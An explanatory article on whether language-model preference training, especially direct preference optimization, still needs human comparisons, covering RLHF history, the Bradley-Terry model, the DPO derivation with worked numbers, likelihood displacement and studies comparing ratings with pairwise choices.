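# Whether Language Models Still Need Human Comparisons When No Reward Model Is Trained

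## What are human comparisons, and what would make them essential?

Human comparisons are judgements in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. Companies that build language models have collected them since about 2019 to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that does what people ask. In the original procedure, the developer uses the comparisons to train a second neural network, the reward model, to score answers, and then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Direct preference methods omit the reward model. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Omitting the reward model leaves open whether training still requires comparisons between answers, and whether people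 have to make them.

### From text predictor to assistant

In pretraining, developers train a large network to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a huge body of text. The resulting language model can continue almost any passage fluently, but that is a different task from helping a user. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. An assistant should know about the misconception but should not repeat it in half of its answers on the subject.

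The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used, with the help of about 40 contractors, to turn its model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. It has three stages.

1. *Supervised fine-tuning.* The contractors wrote model answers, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
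2. *Reward modelling.* For about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked several answers that the company's own models had written. OpenAI then trained a reward model to predict which answer a contractor would prefer.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* The language model wrote answers to about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores. No person labelled anything at this stage.

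In the third stage the language model goes by the name of *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers. A frozen copy of the model from the first stage serves as the *reference model*, and the training objective includes a penalty for leaving it behind:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

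Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is an answer from the policy π, and *r* is the reward model's score. The second term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for answers like the ones it was fitted to, so a policy that moves far enough from the reference model can get high scores for bad text. The penalty also keeps the policy from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

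OpenAI's contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, but some of that gain came from the written demonstrations. InstructGPT won about 73% of the time against a model of the same size fine-tuned only on the demonstrations, which better measures what the comparisons and the reinforcement learning added.

### Where the practice came from

Measuring quality by comparison is much older than language models. In 1927, *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, showed how to place handwriting specimens or children's drawings on a scale of excellence without asking anyone for a number. A judge says only which of two specimens is better and may not call them equal. Judges are not always consistent, and the method relies on this variation, using the proportion of judgements in favour of one specimen to determine its distance from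 the other. A 55 to 45 split places two specimens close together on the scale, while a 90 to 10 split places them far apart. The zero of the scale is arbitrary because comparisons reveal only distances.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) brought comparisons into modern reinforcement learning in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents by showing contractors pairs of one- to two-second clips of behaviour and asking which was better. They found that in some domains people gave comparisons more easily than numerical scores. A contractor typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair, and about an hour of comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a movement for which nobody had a ready-made formula.

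In the same work, Christiano and colleagues used a reward model to reduce the amount of human feedback they needed. Reinforcement learning takes hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and they judged it impractical for a person to react to all of it. They fitted the reward model to a small number of human comparisons and used its predictions in place of human feedback everywhere else, so people saw less than 1% of what the agent did. The reward model was not an independent source of preferences, since it was learned from those comparisons.

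*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) applied the scheme to summaries of Reddit posts. Human judges preferred the resulting summaries to the dataset's reference summaries 61% of the time, according to *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022). InstructGPT then extended the scheme from summarization to whatever prompts OpenAI's customers submitted.

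### What an annotator sees

Nathan Lambert, who has written a textbook on RLHF, opens a lecture, *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, with a typical pair of responses. Two assistants were asked for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One wrote neat rhymed couplets in which the fish finds an ocean in her heart, and the other wrote looser verse with a joke about a three-second memory. No fact determines which poem is better, but most readers will prefer one, and annotators record theirs with a click.

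People often compare two replies partway through a longer conversation. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes the interface that the AI company Anthropic built for this. A crowdworker typed a request, saw two replies, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued the conversation from there, so each conversation yielded about four comparisons. In a separate task, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

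Interfaces differ in how much they let the annotator express. Training usually discards most of the difference.

| Format | What the annotator can record | What training keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way choice (Stiennon and colleagues) | Which summary is better | The winner and the loser |
| Choice with ties (Christiano and colleagues) | Either clip, "equally good" or "cannot compare" | A tie counts half for each clip; incomparable pairs drop out |
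| Five-point scale (Lambert) | Much better or better on either side, or a tie | Usually only the direction |
| Eight-point scale (Bai and colleagues) | Four strengths of preference on either side, no tie | The direction; the weakest preferences drop out |
| Ranking of four to nine answers (Ouyang and colleagues) | An order | Every pair in the order, from 6 to 36 per prompt |

Anthropic's workers could mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but Bai and colleagues gave every comparison they kept the same weight. A slight preference for one reply's wording therefore counted as much as the rejection of a dangerous reply.

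The label also doesn't measure absolute quality. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that the chosen answer need not be correct. Both answers in a pair may be wrong, or both right, and the label still carries information about which is better. Annotators can instead rate a single answer, for example by giving it four points out of five. Google's dialogue model LaMDA used absolute ratings like this. Developers can also create pairs from ratings by matching a highly rated answer with a lower-rated one, as UltraFeedback's developers did, so a dataset of preference pairs doesn't prove that anyone compared two answers side by side.

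### From choices to scores

To get from clicks to scores, developers assume that each answer has a hidden score and that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two. This is the Bradley-Terry model, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. For a prompt *x* and answers *y*₁ and *y*₂,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},\qquad d=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

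Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1.10 gives 75%, or odds of three to one. Differences add up, so the model also predicts preferences for pairs that nobody has compared. If answer A beats B with 75% probability and B beats C with 75%, then A must beat C with 90%. This strong assumption about people rules out cases where annotators tend to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. Write *y*ᵥᵥ for the winner and *y*ₗ for the loser of each pair, and σ for the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The loss to minimize is then

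$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

If the reward model scores the winner 1.10 above the loser, the pair adds −log 0.75, about 0.29, to the loss. If it scores the loser higher by the same margin, the pair adds −log 0.25, about 1.39, and training pushes the two scores towards the right order. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt would change nothing. The zero point is arbitrary, as it was for Thurstone. DPO keeps this loss but replaces the scores with the policy's own probabilities.

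Real annotators fit the formula only roughly. Christiano and colleagues assumed that annotators chose at random 10% of the time, because people make slips even when one clip is plainly better, and the formula alone makes such slips nearly impossible. Still, the fit can be good within the range of ordinary answers. Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on held-out choices and found that those trained only on helpfulness comparisons predicted the probabilities very well, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly under-confident. The scores became unreliable when reinforcement learning pushed the policy towards much higher scores.

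### Three claims in one

"Language models need human comparisons" can mean that training needs relative judgements, that people have to make those judgements, or that people have to make new ones for the model being trained. A training method can refute one of these claims without refuting the others. They are easy to confuse because all three were true of early RLHF, in which OpenAI's contractors compared answers from the models under development.

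*Training needs relative judgements.* A developer could collect only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer and train on those labels with Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which Lambert lists among the alternatives to pairs. If the resulting assistant did as well as one trained on pairs across the full range of requests, relative judgements would be dispensable. Success on a narrower range wouldn't be enough. A model can learn arithmetic without comparisons, from a program that checks the final answer, but this doesn't show that it could learn to write poems about goldfish without them. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected, while classification and question answering made up about 18%.

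*People have to make them.* A counterexample here keeps the pairs but replaces the human judge. Lambert describes a case that needs no judgement: a developer asks a model to describe the ocean, once with the instruction to write only in lowercase and once without it, and a few lines of code confirm which answer obeys. For qualities that code can't check, such as tone or clarity, a language model can judge the answers against written criteria. But the judges that Rafailov and colleagues mention had themselves been trained on human feedback, so a recipe that uses such a judge shows only that a developer can do without *new* human labels. Showing that human comparisons are dispensable altogether would require a judge that was also trained without them.

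A developer could refute the claim that people have to make new comparisons for each model by training on an old public dataset, in which people compared other models' answers, and matching the results of a rival who paid for new comparisons of its current model's answers. Reuse was part of DPO's appeal from the start, and Rafailov and colleagues expected practitioners to prefer existing public datasets to gathering their own. But Anthropic retrained its models roughly every week on new comparisons, and Bai and colleagues report a marked improvement, though they add that the quality of their crowdworkers probably rose over the same period. Lambert says the field works on the assumption that preference data should be *on-policy*, meaning that the answers come from the model in training or a close relative, but concedes that the need for this "is not well documented".

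On-policy data can be collected without new human labels. A developer can sample new answers from the current model every day and have an existing reward model or an AI judge compare them. Evidence that on-policy data helps therefore doesn't show that people must keep labelling. An experiment that changes both the answers and the judges cannot show which change made the difference.

Human comparisons can be worth their price without being necessary. They are necessary if no recipe without them reaches the same behaviour, so a single working counterexample would show that they are not. They are worth their price if they improve a model more than spending the same money elsewhere would. Developers' buying decisions are mainly evidence about whether comparisons are worth the price. Lambert reports that many new teams use AI feedback or ready-made reward models to avoid the cost and trouble of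 collecting human data, but a team may do that while believing that human labels are better. Similarly, a laboratory that keeps paying for human comparisons has not shown that nothing else would work. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down as a rule. If they were right, the poems are a better test of the case for human comparisons than the lowercase ocean example.

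## Why does training without a reward model still need comparisons?

DPO takes its scores from the policy's own probabilities, but it still fits them to labelled pairs. The derivation by Rafailov and colleagues shows where the information about good and bad answers enters.

### From the objective to the loss

The derivation starts from the penalized objective of RLHF: average reward, minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. The KL divergence is itself an average, over the policy's answers, of log(π/π_ref), so both terms fit inside one average. Dividing by −β turns the maximization into a minimization:

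$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right]=\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator on the right multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with its reward. The resulting weights don't add up to one, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their sum, known as the partition function, fixes that:

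$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimize now equals the KL divergence between π and π\*, minus log Z(x), which does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π\*.

For example, suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The reference model gives them probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With β = 1, the weights are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, and their sum Z is 2.79. The optimal policy therefore gives the answers probabilities of 18%, 29% and 53%. Halving β weakens the penalty and raises C's probability to 80%.

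A real prompt has far too many possible answers for anyone to add up, and Rafailov and colleagues consider Z(x) expensive even to estimate. They got round the problem by solving the formula for the reward instead of the policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

In the toy case, the first term is −1.03 for A, −0.03 for B and 0.97 for C. Each value is the original reward minus log Z, which is 1.03 here, so the values are one apart, as the rewards were. The first term can therefore be used as a score, called the *implicit reward*. Anyone with the trained policy and the reference model can compute it for any answer.

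The unknown Z(x) disappears when the formula meets a comparison. Under the Bradley-Terry model only the difference between two scores matters, and both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, so the same β log Z(x) appears in both scores and cancels. Putting the remaining terms into the reward model's loss, with the trainable policy π_θ in place of π\*, gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

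Lambert's *Lecture 6* implements this loss in four lines of code. Each pair requires four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. The reference model is frozen, so the developer can compute its two in advance. The policy does not generate any answers during training.

Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, with this substitution, a policy can still represent any set of preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward model could express. Two reward functions that differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt predict the same choices and have the same optimal policy. Each family of such functions contains exactly one with the form of an implicit reward, provided that the reference model gives every answer a nonzero probability. The worked example below shows why the proof doesn't establish which policy training will reach from a finite set of pairs.

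### One pair, worked through

This example uses β = 0.1 and one labelled pair. The reference model assigns a log-probability of −40 to the preferred answer and −42 to the rejected one. Values around −40 are ordinary even for a short answer, because an answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The margin in the table is the difference between the two answers' implicit rewards.

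| State of the policy | Preferred | Rejected | Margin | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −40 | −42 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Preferred up, rejected down | −38 | −47 | 0.7 | 0.403 | 0.33 |
| Same policy, label flipped | −47 | −38 | −0.7 | 1.103 | 0.67 |
| Both down | −41 | −50 | 0.7 | 0.403 | 0.33 |

At the start, the policy is a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the predicted chance of the annotator's choice is 50%. The loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. In the second row, the preferred answer has gained 2 and the rejected answer has lost 5. Multiplying by β gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.5. Their difference of 0.7 corresponds to a predicted chance of 67% and a loss of 0.403. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the same policy would have a loss of 1.103.

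The last column comes from the gradient, which determines how each training step changes the policy. Writing r̂ for the implicit reward,

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_l)-\hat r(x,y_w)\big)\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second bracket sets the direction of the step, towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. The factor in front of it weights the step by the probability that the implicit rewards currently give to the *wrong* choice. This weight starts at 0.50. It drops to 0.33 once the policy ranks the pair correctly by a margin of 0.7, and it would be about 0.05 at a margin of 3. If the label is flipped at the 0.7 margin, the weight is 0.67, so a pair ranked wrongly by that margin moves the policy about twice as much as one ranked correctly by it.

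Rafailov and colleagues found that this weight matters. They tried a simpler loss, unlikelihood, which raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one without any weighting. When summarizing forum posts, the model trained this way repeated the word "when" for several lines. They attribute the failure to unconstrained minimization, since a log-probability has no lower limit and the push against the rejected answer does not weaken. In DPO the push weakens as the margin grows, although it never stops.

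### What the derivation says about the need for comparisons

DPO removes the reward model and a training stage, but its loss still needs a label for which of two answers a person preferred. The rest of the loss comes from the policy and the reference model, which both existed before anyone compared the answers, so only the label determines which answer training should favour.

Suppose the labels had been chosen by coin flip. At the start, the weight is 0.50 for either label, so the two possible steps are exactly opposite and average to zero. A policy that had reached −38 and −47 would have an average loss of 0.753, midway between 0.403 and 1.103 and worse than the starting loss of 0.693. On average, uninformative labels keep the policy at the reference model.

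The rejected answer contributes information too. Rafailov and colleagues trained a summarization model to imitate only the preferred summaries and found no significant improvement over the model they started from. DPO, which also used the rejected summaries, did improve on the starting model. Imitation may have added so little because the starting model had already learned from human-written summaries, so the result might not hold for a model without that training.

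The derivation supports the claim that training needs relative judgements, but only for DPO and its relatives. It assumes the Bradley-Terry model, so it requires pairs from the start. It does not rule out other losses that use different feedback, such as those of KTO or SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), which learns from demonstrations.

The derivation does not address whether people must make the judgements. The loss has no term for the labeller, so a pair has the same effect whether an expert, a crowdworker or a program labelled it. Lambert says in the same lecture that these methods need feedback data, but "not necessarily human feedback data".

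The answers may also come from any source. Rafailov and colleagues describe a recipe in which the developer samples both answers from the reference model. They suggest a further step for public datasets whose answers came from another model that the developer cannot obtain. The developer first fine-tunes the reference model on the dataset's preferred answers, to bring it closer to the text it will score.

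Their own experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, already varied the source of the labels:

- *Sentiment.* GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and the aim was a positive review. No person compared anything. A sentiment classifier ranked four continuations of each of 25,000 openings, which made six pairs per opening. DPO achieved a higher average score from the classifier than PPO at every distance from the reference model.
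- *Summarization.* The 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J learned from the human comparisons of Reddit summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected with a different model. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO.
- *Dialogue.* Pythia-2.8B learned from Anthropic's set of 170,000 dialogues with human labels. GPT-4 preferred DPO's answers to the dataset's own preferred answers more often than not. They did about as well as the best of 128 sampled answers, with a reward model choosing the best.

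Nobody made new human comparisons to train these models. The summarization and dialogue results are therefore early evidence that old comparisons of other models' answers can be enough to improve a model. Rafailov and colleagues did not also train a model on fresh comparisons, so it is unknown how much those would have added. The advantage over PPO was found in small models early in the method's history, and later work comparing direct training with reward-model training complicates that finding.

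### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

The last row of the table shows a weakness in the loss, which can decrease even when the preferred answer becomes less likely. The log-probability of the preferred answer has fallen from −40 to −41, which leaves it with 37% of its original probability. The log-probability of the rejected answer has fallen by 8, so the margin is still 0.7 and the loss is still 0.403. Lambert shows the same pattern in a real run with a 1-billion-parameter version of the open model Olmo, where the margin between preferred and rejected answers widens while the log-probability of the preferred answers drifts down.

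*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this phenomenon *likelihood displacement*. Probabilities add up to one, so when the preferred answer loses probability, other answers must gain it. The paper calls the displacement benign if those answers are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as answers with the opposite meaning.

They reduced the problem to a single prompt, in which the model read a statement and answered with one word, such as "Yes", "No" or "Never". After DPO training on a single pair, the probability of the preferred word fell by 0.21 to 0.96 in every setting. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as "yes" without the capital. When they trained the smaller OLMo-1B to prefer "No"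 to "Never", "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

This happens because of how a language model picks its next word. The network turns the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and scores every word by how well the word's own vector lines up with it. A DPO step moves the prompt's vector in the direction of the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. "No" and "Never" share much of their meaning, so the subtraction removes the shared part, and what remains can point towards "Yes".

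For longer answers the gradient gives the same intuition. Let *g*_w and *g*_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities. To a first approximation, one small step on the pair changes the log-probability of the preferred answer in proportion to

$$\lVert g_w\rVert^2-g_w\cdot g_l$$

The first term is the effect of making the preferred answer more likely, and the second is the side effect of making the rejected answer less likely. If the answers are unrelated, the second term is near zero and the preferred answer becomes more likely. If they are similar and the rejected answer has the larger gradient, the second term outweighs the first and both answers become less likely. Razin and colleagues derived a measure with the same structure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which uses the network's internal vectors for the two answers. A high score means that the model's representations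 of the two answers are hard to tell apart.

They tested the score on UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, by training models on sets of 512 pairs taken from different points in the ranking. In every model, the higher a set's score, the more probability its preferred answers lost. In low-scoring sets, the preferred answers gained probability, as one would naively expect of DPO. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict displacement, so a developer cannot find the troublesome pairs just by looking for similar wording.

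In a further experiment, displacement partly undid safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to use DPO to increase refusals in two models that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers to every request, and a judge model marked which answers were refusals. The researchers always preferred a refusal to an answer that complied. In more than 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals, so a reward model chose the preferred one. Training lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

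Razin and colleagues tried three remedies. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates above where they had started. Adding a loss term that imitates the preferred answers kept refusal rates from falling but raised them less. Training on human-labelled pairs written by a varied set of models also avoided displacement, but this does not show that the human labels themselves helped, because the answers changed too. The filter worked with the original automatic labels and changed only which pairs remained, which suggests that the similarity of the answers caused the displacement.

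The experiment also complicates the advice to sample answers from the model being trained. A model that already behaves well will often produce two good answers of the same kind, and comparing them doesn't show that either is better than a bad answer. An annotator who prefers "No" to "Never" also knows that "Yes" would be worse, but the comparison doesn't record that.

Razin and colleagues do not claim that displacement is usually harmful. Developers have successfully used direct methods to improve general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign in those settings. Their theory also uses a simplified network to describe the instantaneous effect of a training step.

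*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a single DPO step that raised the probability of the preferred answer and reworded versions of it, lowered that of the rejected answer, and barely changed that of unrelated answers. It calls the effect on reworded answers semantic spillover and proposes it as a possible cause of displacement. If updates spread to similar answers in this way, lowering the probability of a rejected answer would also lower that of a preferred answer that resembles it.

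In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) traced part of the problem to the derivation of DPO. They proved that the same DPO loss also follows from a different objective, whose penalty covers only the answers in the dataset, typically two per prompt. This weaker penalty lets the policy move probability to other answers freely. If at least one of those has a reward as high as the answers in the pair, then in the optimal policy both answers in the pair keep at most 1/e, or 37%, of their reference probability. The preferred answer at −41 in the worked example is exactly at that limit. A developer who minimizes the DPO loss may therefore believe that the penalty keeps the policy near the reference model for all answers, when the pairs constrain it only on the answers they contain.

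Pipano and colleagues then followed individual answers while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four passes through the data. Of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass, 99.63% kept losing it in each of the next three. Quality also fell. Judged by GPT-4, the DPO model won 51.8% of comparisons with the starting model after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four.

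Their alternative loss, SquaredPO, strengthens the penalty on an answer as its probability falls. Only 4.21% of the answers that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it, and the win rate stayed near 51% over all passes. Preferred answers still lost probability on average, though less than under DPO, and after a single pass DPO's win rate was equal or slightly higher. DPO's decline over later passes may be partly due to a weak penalty. Pipano and colleagues used β = 0.01, while Rafailov and colleagues had used 0.5 for Reddit summaries, though with a different model. The win rates also come from one model and one dataset, and from fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network.

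*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still describes displacement as a critical issue for direct methods. It argues that pairs of similar answers may contain useful information even when they are unsuitable for a margin-based loss. If so, discarding them, as the CHES filter does, wastes some of what the annotators provided.

### Variants that change the loss and keep the pairs

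Researchers have proposed many modifications of DPO, and Lambert thinks the choice among them matters far less than the starting model and the data. Three of the best-known modifications each change a different part of the loss.

Identity preference optimization (IPO) sets a target for the margin between the two answers, whereas DPO always favors a larger one. If *h* is the difference between the two log-ratios before multiplication by β, the DPO loss for a pair is −log σ(β*h*), which always falls as *h* grows. The IPO loss is (*h* − 1/(2β))², which is lowest when *h* equals 1/(2β). With β = 0.1 the target is 5, so in the worked pair, where *h* is 7, IPO would slightly reduce the gap. This limits overfitting to labels that a person might have given differently on another day. It does not prevent displacement, since *h* is 7 whether the preferred answer is at −38 or −41, and Razin and colleagues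 observed displacement with IPO as well.

Simple preference optimization (SimPO) drops the reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token, so that length alone does not lower the score, and requires the preferred answer to win by a set margin γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

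Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) also does without a reference model, and it combines preference training with supervised fine-tuning in a single stage. One term of its loss trains the model to imitate the preferred answer. The other compares the odds of the preferred and rejected answers, where an answer's odds are the probability that the model gives it divided by the probability that it doesn't. The imitation term directly counteracts a fall in the preferred answer's probability, although Razin and colleagues left testing ORPO for displacement to future work. All three losses still need a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt.

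## What does a comparison tell a model that a fixed reward does not?

DPO learns from pairs of answers, but a sceptic can object that these comparisons add nothing to a good reward function. Under the Bradley-Terry model, anyone with the correct scores for two answers can calculate how often people will prefer one to the other. In the toy example, where A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, annotators would choose B over A 73% of the time and C over A 88% of the time.

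A comparison also carries little information. A choice between two answers gives at most one bit, and at most 0.47 bits if one answer was already 90% likely to win. A rating on a five-point scale can give up to 2.3 bits.

The objection would hold if developers had the correct reward function, but none do, and no such function exists for people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Developers instead have reward models fitted to a limited set of past judgements, programs that check a single property, and checklists that somebody wrote. A comparison can add information where any of these is too coarse or out of date.

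### Judgements without a shared scale

An annotator who rates answers has to decide what three out of five means and apply it consistently, while one who compares two answers needs no such scale. *PREFAB* (Moon, Melhart and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about recording emotions, which it treats as relative. It found that a model trained on judgments of which of two moments in a video game was more arousing located sharp changes in arousal better than one trained on numerical values.

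If ratings are too coarse, people should still prefer one of two answers they rate the same. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) collected both ratings and preferences on the same pairs of answers. Annotators rated each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness and four other qualities, then marked which answer was better and by how much. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not call them equal. Their preferences had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

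The same people rated the answers before choosing between them, so their ratings may have influenced their choices. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, avoided this problem by collecting ratings and choices independently. They report that the two disagree on about 60% of pairs, both for people and for GPT-3.5-Turbo. In most of these disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other did not. The higher-rated answer lost the direct comparison in about 14% of the 500 pairs that people judged.

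Ordinary inconsistency between annotators may account for much of this disagreement. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with those of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Under the same scoring, agreement between their ratings and choices was about 63%, so switching format caused about as much disagreement as switching annotator.

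The difference in ties is harder to dismiss. People's ratings tied on 41% of pairs, while their choices tied on 31%. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the same pattern, with 57% for ratings and 47% for choices. Comparing therefore seems to produce finer distinctions than rating, whether a person or a model does it.

The feedback format may also affect which qualities annotators reward. In one case that Bansal and colleagues examined, annotators who compared two answers favoured the denser one, while those who rated the answers separately marked it down for its density. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 answers. When people compared these picks with answers from an older OpenAI model, the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the rating-trained model's 39.2%. When people rated the answers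 instead, the rating-trained model's picks did better by less than a percentage point. A developer who both trains and evaluates with choices may therefore overestimate how much training on choices helps.

Wang and colleagues compared the two formats more directly by training reward models on ratings or choices of the same answers, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 pairs in which the model must score the better answer higher. The best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0, and the best trained only on choices scored 92.7. The researchers concluded that the format hardly matters as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded. A model trained first on ratings and then on choices scored 93.7, which suggests that each format contains information the other lacks, although training on ratings may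 just have given the second stage a better starting point.

Ratings also indicate how good an answer is on its own, which comparisons cannot. The rating-trained model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful, so a developer can discard every answer that scores below 3. The best model trained on comparisons produced scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on the benchmark, which can be interpreted only relative to the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

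### Criteria that people can apply but not write down

Lambert gives a common explanation of why preference data works: telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier, for both people and AI models, than writing a good one. Stating what makes an answer good may be as hard as writing one. A checklist contains only the criteria that somebody thought of, but an annotator's choice can reflect anything that influenced it, including a rhythm or a joke that the annotator could not have described in advance.

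Wang and colleagues' annotators recorded which of two answers they preferred and why. The researchers trained one version of a language model to write a justification before naming the better answer, and another to give only the verdict. The verdict-only version scored 90.0 on RewardBench, against 88.1 for the version trained on justifications. The researchers suggest that a model can learn why one answer is better from verdicts alone, and can do so more effectively than by following written explanations.

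The breakdown by category weakens that reading. Bare verdicts gained most on mathematics and code, where they scored 90.9 against 84.9 for justifications. On difficult chat comparisons, the category closest to what the annotators had judged, justifications did slightly better, at 82.2 against 80.0. The justifications were also free-form and covered only about 6,600 tasks. The experiment shows that labels can work without reasons, but it doesn't show that annotators' reasons for preferring one chat answer to another can't be put into words.

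Human judgements in any format reflect any criteria that people have but cannot state. Someone can give a poem four out of five without explaining why. A dataset from several years ago still reflects its annotators' unwritten criteria, and a reward model fitted to it retains whatever it learned of them. The fixed rewards that leave these criteria out are programs and written checklists.

### Strength of preference

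A single click records which answer won but not by how much. As in Thurstone's method, the strength of the preference appears only in the share of people who pick each answer. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give the formula that connects this share to the policy. If a proportion *p* of annotators prefer *y*₁ to *y*₂, the ideal DPO policy satisfies

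$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The left side is the margin between the two implicit rewards. A 55% share requires a margin of 0.20, a 75% share 1.10, and a 90% share 2.20. The effect on the policy depends heavily on β. With β = 1, a 75% share triples the odds of the first answer relative to the second. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000.

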